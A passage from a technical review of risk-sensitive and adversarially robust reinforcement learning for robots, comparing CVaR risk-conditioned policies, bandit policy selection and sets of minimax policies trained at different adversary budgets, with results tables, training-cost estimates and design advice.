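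The short trials probably contributed to this choice. Each lasted 10 control steps, or a fifth of a second at the robot's 50 commands per second. A policy can earn good rewards in many such trials and then fall, and the reward function has no separate penalty for a fall. If the robot earned nothing after falling, multiplying each policy's reward per second by its time upright gives rough totals of 78 for α = 0.05, 67 for α = 0.25 and 70 for PPO. By this estimate, the cautious policy would have scored highest over the full 80 seconds.

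An operator might still prefer the bandit's choice. When Zeng and Dixit commanded the robot to walk at its full speed of 1 metre per second, the α = 0.05 policy stopped advancing on the ramp and whenever a foot got caught in a hidden cone. The bandit can only trade off falling against standing still correctly if the reward is set to reflect how bad each one is. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit does not account for the risk of a run going wrong, and they leave an explicit risk measure to future work. A bandit could rank policies by the CVaR of their returns, but it would need far more trials.

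After 500 trials with three policies, L is at least 14.6, so a policy with 100 trials still has a bonus of at least 0.44R from the last term alone. But PPO's mean reward on the ramp was only 11% below that of the α = 0.25 policy. The bandit probably settled within 500 trials because it used a value of R well below the true range of returns, which speeds up the choice but removes the formula's guarantee.

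### Delay and changing conditions

Two minutes is almost ten times as long as the α = 0.25 policy took to cross the ramp (12.5 seconds). A bandit therefore suits a robot that stays on one kind of ground. Distance and predicted spread can change α within a single step, but they help only if the robot still has room to react, because a low α can make it brake instead of accelerate but can't shorten its stopping distance.

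The bandit is slower still when conditions change, because its averages include all past returns. Suppose PPO averages 1.35 per second over 400 trials on flat ground, then 1.18 on the ramp. Ignoring the bonuses, its overall average would take another 123 trials, or about 25 seconds, to drop below the 1.31 that α = 0.25 averaged on flat ground. PPO would probably have fallen by then. Zeng and Dixit suggest averaging only recent returns, which adds another setting to tune.

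Faster rules can make the robot oscillate. For example, a distance rule lowers α near a wall, so the robot becomes cautious and backs away. α then rises, and the robot heads for the wall again. Letting α fall at once but rise slowly would reduce this oscillation.

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, worked out how much such changes hurt performance in a simpler setting. At each of T steps, a learner chooses a decision x_t and incurs a random loss whose distribution may change over time. The decision does not affect later steps, and the loss is convex, so the learner can improve steadily by following gradients. *Dynamic regret* is the sum, over all steps, of the difference between the CVaR of the learner's loss and the lowest possible CVaR, both measured at that step's risk level α_t.

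The bound depends on V_f, the total change in the cost function, and V_α, the sum of the absolute changes in α_t. If the learner observes gradients and has enough samples, its average regret per step is at most proportional to ((V_f + V_α)/T)^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If it observes only costs, the exponent is 1/5. To halve the bound, V_f + V_α must therefore fall by a factor of 8 in the first case and 32 in the second. Lowering α once from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.6 to V_α, whereas switching between these levels at each of 100 steps adds 60.

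Changes in the risk level α matter most when α is low. In the full bound, the term for these changes is proportional to 1/α_min², where α_min is the lowest level used, so halving that level quadruples the term. This is because CVaR can move by an amount proportional to the change in 1/α, which is 15 times as large going from 0.3 to 0.2 as going from 1 to 0.9. A designer could therefore make smaller adjustments at the cautious end of the range.

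The analysis does not cover robots, because a robot's decisions affect what happens next. It also takes the sequence of risk levels as given, so a learner that perfectly follows a badly chosen sequence has no regret. The paper's numerical example contains a mistake of this kind. A car park's manager is supposed to become more cautious, but Wang, Wang and Johansson represent this by raising α from 0.5 to 0.8, although a higher α is less cautious in their formula.

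### Caution changes the data

The risk level affects where the robot goes and therefore what it can learn. Schubert and colleagues saw this when they trained the four-legged robot without varying its friction and mass. In some runs, α stayed low, and the robot explored little and performed badly. In a successful run, the robot learned to walk after about 150,000 steps, and walking took it into new parts of the task. A cautious robot may never collect the evidence that would justify taking more risk. A novelty signal can make this worse because the places the robot avoids stay unfamiliar.

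The bandit avoids this trap by trying policies it has rarely used, but on a real robot those trials can cause damage. After 1,250 steps on the ramp, about 25 seconds, the bandit was still choosing PPO 54% of the time, and PPO failed in 70% of its own ramp runs. A designer can limit the damage by excluding policies that did badly in validation tests or by starting with the most cautious policy that still moves the robot.

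### An adversary who can influence the signal

If α follows a signal, an adversary can change the robot's caution by manipulating that signal. If a rule sets α from the distance to obstacles, a glass panel that laser beams pass through would leave α at 1 until the robot hits it. Someone could surround the robot with boxes so that α falls and the robot stops working. If a bandit algorithm chooses the policy, an attacker could leave the ground clear until the algorithm favors the fastest policy, then put down obstacles.

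None of the studies in this section tested a deliberate attack on its signal. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon trained with random laser errors of about 1 centimetre, which are much milder than an attack. *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that methods like theirs and the one by Lin and colleagues lack explicit safety guarantees even when the observations are only noisy.

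A simple defence is to let the signal move α only between the lowest level that passed validation and a maximum the operator sets by hand. An attacker can then slow the robot but can't make it take more risk than the operator intended. The robot loses some of the speed that adaptation could offer in open areas. This defence also doesn't protect against rapid switching, so tests before deployment should include trips where α jumps between these limits at awkward moments, such as halfway through a doorway.

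## Comparison with one minimax policy per adversary budget

A designer can train several minimax policies, each against an adversary with a different budget, instead of one policy with an adjustable risk level. The operator then sets the degree of caution by choosing a physical limit, such as the strongest push the robot should withstand. This training can also prepare the robot for disturbances that no value of α describes, such as attacks on its sensors. But each budget needs its own training run, and a budget that is too high can make the robot overcautious or prevent it from learning the task.

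### Training a policy for each budget

The designer chooses K budgets, for example pushes of up to 0, 1, 2 and 4 newtons. For each budget, a controller and an adversary take turns learning, and the program caps the adversary's pushes at the budget. The designer then freezes each controller and trains a new adversary against it, because the controller may have learned to handle only its original adversary. The operator receives the K controllers and a record of how each performed with and without disturbances.

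Pinto and colleagues compared adversarial training with an ordinary algorithm, using 50 controllers per task. On four simulated robots, the adversarially trained controllers had a higher mean return even when nothing disturbed them. Pinto and colleagues justified the method with a form of CVaR that averages the return within each environment, such as a floor with a certain friction, and then averages those means over the worst fraction α of environments. RC-DSAC and similar methods instead apply CVaR to the returns of single episodes, where a bad return can come from a slippery floor or from bad luck on a good one.

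### Performance with and without disturbances

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports returns under six kinds of attack on a robot's observations. The attacker could change the observations by up to 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. SA and RADIAL are established methods of training against such attacks.

| Training | Hopper: no attack | Hopper: worst attack | Walker2d: no attack | Walker2d: worst attack |
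|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no robust training) | 3,081 | 79 | 4,662 | 336 |
| SA | 3,518 | 1,286 | 4,875 | 997 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 | 993 | 2,531 | 426 |

SA improved the return under the worst attack on both robots without lowering the normal return. On Walker2d, RADIAL's normal return was 46% lower than PPO's, and its return under attack was only 90 points higher. The amount of normal return lost in exchange for robustness therefore depends heavily on the training method, even when the adversary budget is the same.

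In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) further trained a trained HalfCheetah controller against attacks of one constant strength (the budget), and repeated this for several strengths. Each controller held up well at the strength it had trained on, but much less well against far weaker or far stronger attacks. An operator can therefore lose performance by picking a budget that is either too high or too low. Controllers that trained on random strengths coped with a wider range. These results come from one simulated robot and three training runs per setting.

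Lee and Lee trained each method 20 times and tested it against pushes instead of sensor attacks. Their simpler task was to balance a pole on a cart. The table gives the mean cost, so lower is better.

| Training | No push | Constant push of 6 | Worst change in masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Pinto and colleagues' adversary, budget 2.5 | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
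| Lee and Lee's adversary, budget 2.5 | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Here the standard adversary made almost no difference. The results were very different for a pole with two links, where a fall ended the episode and the adversary's budget was 5. Under a constant push of 4, controllers from every older method, including those trained against the standard adversary, fell in at least 54% of episodes. Training with a budget of 5 therefore does not guarantee that a controller can withstand a push of 4. Lee and Lee's controllers fell in only 8% of episodes at a push of 4, but in 78% at a push of 6, just outside the budget.

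On the two-link pole, training with random pushes gave a lower cost than training with the standard adversary for test pushes of up to 2. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come simply from having disturbances in the training data. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) supports this with the opposite case, a controller that collected all its experience without attacks. It did well in calm conditions but much worse under strong attacks, even though its updates assumed an adversary. A likely reason is that the data contained only stable states, so the controller never learned to recover from the states that a series of attacks leads to.

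### When the budget is too high

Overcaution can be the correct solution to a minimax problem with too large a budget. Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a bridge, loses 1 for falling off and gets 0 for staying on the bank. Gusts normally blow it off on 2% of crossings, so crossing is worth 0.96 on average. If the adversary can cause a fall more than half the time, crossing has a negative worst-case value, and the minimax policy stays on the bank however rare strong gusts are. A well-trained risk-conditioned policy accounts for their frequency and crosses at any α above 0.04.

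Schott and colleagues found the same behaviour in a small grid world, where a minimax planner that assumed a large adversary budget avoided the path to the goal. They weaken the attack wherever it would make the task hopeless, so that in every state the robot can still earn a fixed share c of the gap between its best return without attacks and its best return under the strongest attack. With c = 0.3, the planner reached the goal.

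A strong adversary also spoils a learning controller's training data. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker learning to run against an adversary. In many of them the walker was close to the ground, far from upright and barely moving, and a robot in that position learns little about running. They then tried an adversary that eased off when the walker was already unstable, and the walker's returns were higher and varied less between training runs. An adversary that pushed harder at those moments destabilised training and lowered the final return.

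Attacks can also make the controller's estimates too pessimistic. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in this study, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. If they predict 100 and 60, the controller learns from 60, which is 20 below their average. Attacks push the two estimates further apart, so the lower one falls further below the average, adding pessimism the designer did not choose. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between the two estimates.

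Against newly trained adversaries, their full method scored 300 on the running walker and 310 on a running cheetah, compared with 258 and 268 for the standard adversarial method. With five training runs each, both differences are less than two standard errors. Their table also gives 261 for ordinary soft actor-critic on the walker, but they measured that score without an attack, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helped.

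Finding a budget that avoids these problems takes experiments. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes a grid search over budgets as simple but rigid and computationally demanding. A designer who wants only one minimax policy may therefore train several, and keeping the whole set then takes little extra work.

### Indirect evidence on CVaR policies

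No published study seems to have compared a risk-conditioned policy with a set of minimax policies given the same total training. The closest evidence comes from tests of policies with a fixed risk level under disturbances not seen in training.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave a theoretical reason why such policies might cope. If a disturbance changes the probabilities of the next state, the loss in mean return is at most

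2γ/(1 − γ) × d × (V_max − V_min),

where d is the largest change in those probabilities for any state and action, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. V_max and V_min are the values of the best and worst states. A disturbance does its damage by sending the robot to worse states, so it matters less if the worst states aren't much worse than the best. Ying and colleagues proved a similar bound for errors in the observations. There, d measures how much the errors change the controller's choice of action, and an extra term covers the immediate rewards. The same gap in values therefore limits the damage from sensor errors, which the CVaR adversary cannot represent.

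The bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 198, so a change in probabilities of only 0.005 allows a loss of 99% of the gap. The link to CVaR is also weak. Ying and colleagues' method, CPPO, maximises the mean return while keeping the CVaR above a floor. That floor applies to the average value of the worst starting states, not to the value of the worst state the robot can reach later. If the robot always starts upright, the floor guarantees little about its return after a stumble.

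The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Ying and colleagues reported that CPPO was more robust than ordinary algorithms and earlier CVaR methods when they disturbed the observations or dynamics of simulated robots. They did not set out to compare it with adversarial training. Zeng and Dixit found CPPO unstable and slow to learn on their four-legged robot, but their modified version trained well. Its results with delayed commands show that training at a low α can help against disturbances that α does not formally cover. The protection is hard to predict, though, because the risk-neutral policy did best in two of the eight test conditions.

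A direct comparison would have to use results, because settings such as α = 0.2 and a budget of 3 newtons have no common scale. A tester could measure each policy's return without disturbances and its return against a newly trained adversary with one fixed test budget. The risk-conditioned policy would win if, for every minimax policy, it had a setting that did at least as well on both measures.

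The return under attack is a distribution, so the tester has to choose how to score it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports the worst return and the CVaR at α = 0.01 and 0.05. The choice of score hardly mattered for the paper's own method on HalfCheetah, where the three scores were 4,164, 4,175 and 4,186, but for an older method on Walker2d they ranged from 714 to 993.

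### Guarantees and settings between the trained ones

An exact minimax solution guarantees that no adversary within the budget can push the mean return below a known value. CVaR training offers a guarantee about the average return over the worst episodes, provided the environment behaves like the simulator. With neural networks, neither guarantee generally holds. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that exact minimax evaluation requires a lot of computation, and that training with learned adversaries is often unstable and often gives robustness to only a narrow range of disturbances.

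A designer can instead look for a guarantee after training. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) computes a lower bound on a trained policy's risk-sensitive score that holds for every sequence of observation errors within a limit. The score uses an exponential utility instead of CVaR, and the bound applies to a smoothed version of the policy. Because such a certificate doesn't require adversarial training, it could in principle be used with either approach, though a risk-conditioned policy would need a separate certificate for each risk level.

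The approaches also differ when the operator wants an untrained setting. If controllers were trained for budgets of 0, 2 and 4 newtons and gusts reach 2.5 newtons, the operator has to choose between the 2-newton controller, which is too weak, and the 4-newton controller, which may be too cautious. Averaging the actions of two controllers is dangerous, because if one would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the averaged action would lead straight into it. A risk-conditioned policy accepts any value in between, and the language-model experiments suggest that intermediate levels can work almost as well as trained ones. The policy still needs testing at those levels, and neither approach is reliable beyond its trained range.

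### What each approach costs

A minimax run takes up to twice as much training as an ordinary run, because in Pinto and colleagues' procedure the controller and the adversary each collect their own episodes. Training K minimax policies therefore takes between K and 2K times as much as one ordinary run.

A risk-conditioned policy needs one training run, which may have to be longer than an ordinary one. Choi and colleagues' conditioned robots needed no more updates than their fixed-level ones (100,000 each), and conditioning added at most 25% to the training time of Liu and colleagues' language models. But the extra crashes of Tang and colleagues' cars at α = 1 suggest that equal training may not always be enough. The table therefore uses a cautious estimate of 3 units for a conditioned run, compared with 2 units for each of six minimax policies. The last column adds three fixed-level policies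 for testing the conditioned one.

| Length of one ordinary run | Six minimax policies | One conditioned policy | Conditioned policy plus three for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 hours | 45 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 4 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| 3 days | 36 days | 9 days | 18 days |

For a robot like Zeng and Dixit's, which learns in 15 minutes, the saving is too small to influence the choice. With three-day runs, the saving is 18 to 27 machine-days. However, a team with six machines could train the minimax set in parallel in 6 days, less time than the single conditioned run would take.

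The advantage disappears if a minimax run takes only 1 unit of training. Lee and Lee trained every method for 100,000 steps, with their standard adversary and its controller taking turns learning within that limit. At 1 unit each, six minimax policies take exactly as much training as the conditioned policy and its three comparison policies combined. Shared pre-training also reduces the training that the minimax set needs. Schott and colleagues trained one controller for 20 million steps and then each robust version for another 30 million. Six versions would take 200 million steps this way, compared with 300 million if each started from scratch. But each minimax policy needs a new adversary for testing, which the table does not count.

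Storing a separate policy for each budget takes significant space only for large models. The controller in Lee and Lee's harder task has about 68,000 parameters, so ten such controllers would take up less than 3 megabytes.

### Methods between the two

A designer can soften a minimax policy by also rewarding good performance in normal conditions. In *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Pan, Chen and Lin (2023) did this for a program that packs boxes as they arrive on a conveyor. The program sees the next few boxes, and an adversary may move any one of them to the front. The number of visible boxes acts as the adversary's budget. Training maximises

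J_normal + λ J_worst,

where J is the mean share of the bin that the program fills, and the weight λ is at most 1. Applied to the bridge, this objective makes overcaution much less likely. Even if the adversary can cause a fall on every crossing, crossing scores 0.96 − λ, so the robot crosses for any λ below 0.96.

The program doesn't receive λ as an input, so "adjustable" here means adjustable before training. Pan and colleagues derived a lower bound on the objective that divides one term by (1 − γ)². They set γ to 1 for bin packing, which makes the denominator zero, so the bound gives no guarantee for that task. They reported good average performance and competitive worst-case performance compared with earlier robust methods.

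Schott and colleagues' share c has a similar effect. Roughly, the robot takes a safer route if doing so gains more in the worst case than c/(1 − c) times what it loses in normal conditions. Their best value for HalfCheetah, c = 0.6, therefore corresponds to a λ of about 0.67. With this value, a single controller without an adjustable input beat those trained on random strengths, both in calm conditions and under attack. Controllers trained for one strength were sometimes slightly better at that strength. If other tasks gave the same result, there would be little reason to keep a set of minimax policies. But HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so this task is a weak test of overcaution. Schott and colleagues also found their settings through a grid search, which took many training runs.

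*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) keeps several policies but does not choose them by spacing out budgets. Its training algorithm searches for *non-dominated* policies, those for which no alternative is at least as good against every attack. During use, a bandit algorithm picks among them and, unlike Zeng and Dixit's, is designed for opponents who change their behaviour. The set has to be small for this to work. With standard algorithms of this type, the average loss per trial compared with the best single policy is roughly √(K ln K / T) times the range of returns, for K policies and T trials. After 500 trials, that is about 8% of the range for 3 policies and 45% for 30.

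The most direct combination would be a controller that takes the adversary budget as an input. No published reinforcement-learning controller seems to do this. Schott and colleagues come close by giving the attack strength to their critic, but they do this to choose how hard to attack, and the controller does not receive it. To build such a controller, a designer could draw a random budget for each episode and give it to both the controller and the adversary. A saved step with a push of 2 newtons could train the controller for every budget of 2 newtons or more, much as RC-DSAC reuses each step for many values of α. One training run would give the operator a setting in newtons. However, episodes with a high budget could fill the shared data with falls and worsen the controller's performance at every setting.

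### When to use which

A designer should first check whether one fixed policy does well enough everywhere, as Schott and colleagues' policy did on HalfCheetah. If it does, neither a risk-conditioned policy nor a separate minimax policy for each adversary budget is worth the extra effort.

Separate minimax policies are the better choice when the designer can state the disturbance in physical units and expects it to be persistent or deliberate, as with a drone that has to hold its position in steady wind up to a known strength. The case for separate policies is stronger if training is fast and two or three budgets are enough. Minimax training is also safer against sensor attacks, because a low α gives no specific protection against them.

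A risk-conditioned policy is better when the danger comes from chance events that the simulator already includes at realistic rates, such as pedestrians stepping out of doorways. Minimax training does not account for how rare these events are and may keep the robot from moving at all. Conditioning is also better when training takes days, when the operator needs many degrees of caution, or when the model is too large to store several times.

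Some robots face both kinds of danger. A designer can add random pushes when training a risk-conditioned policy, but this won't match training against a persistent adversary. Lee and Lee's results for a single pole show that random pushes can even do harm. The designer should therefore test the finished policy against a newly trained adversary at each α that operators may use, and train a separate minimax policy if the risk-conditioned policy fails at every one of those settings.
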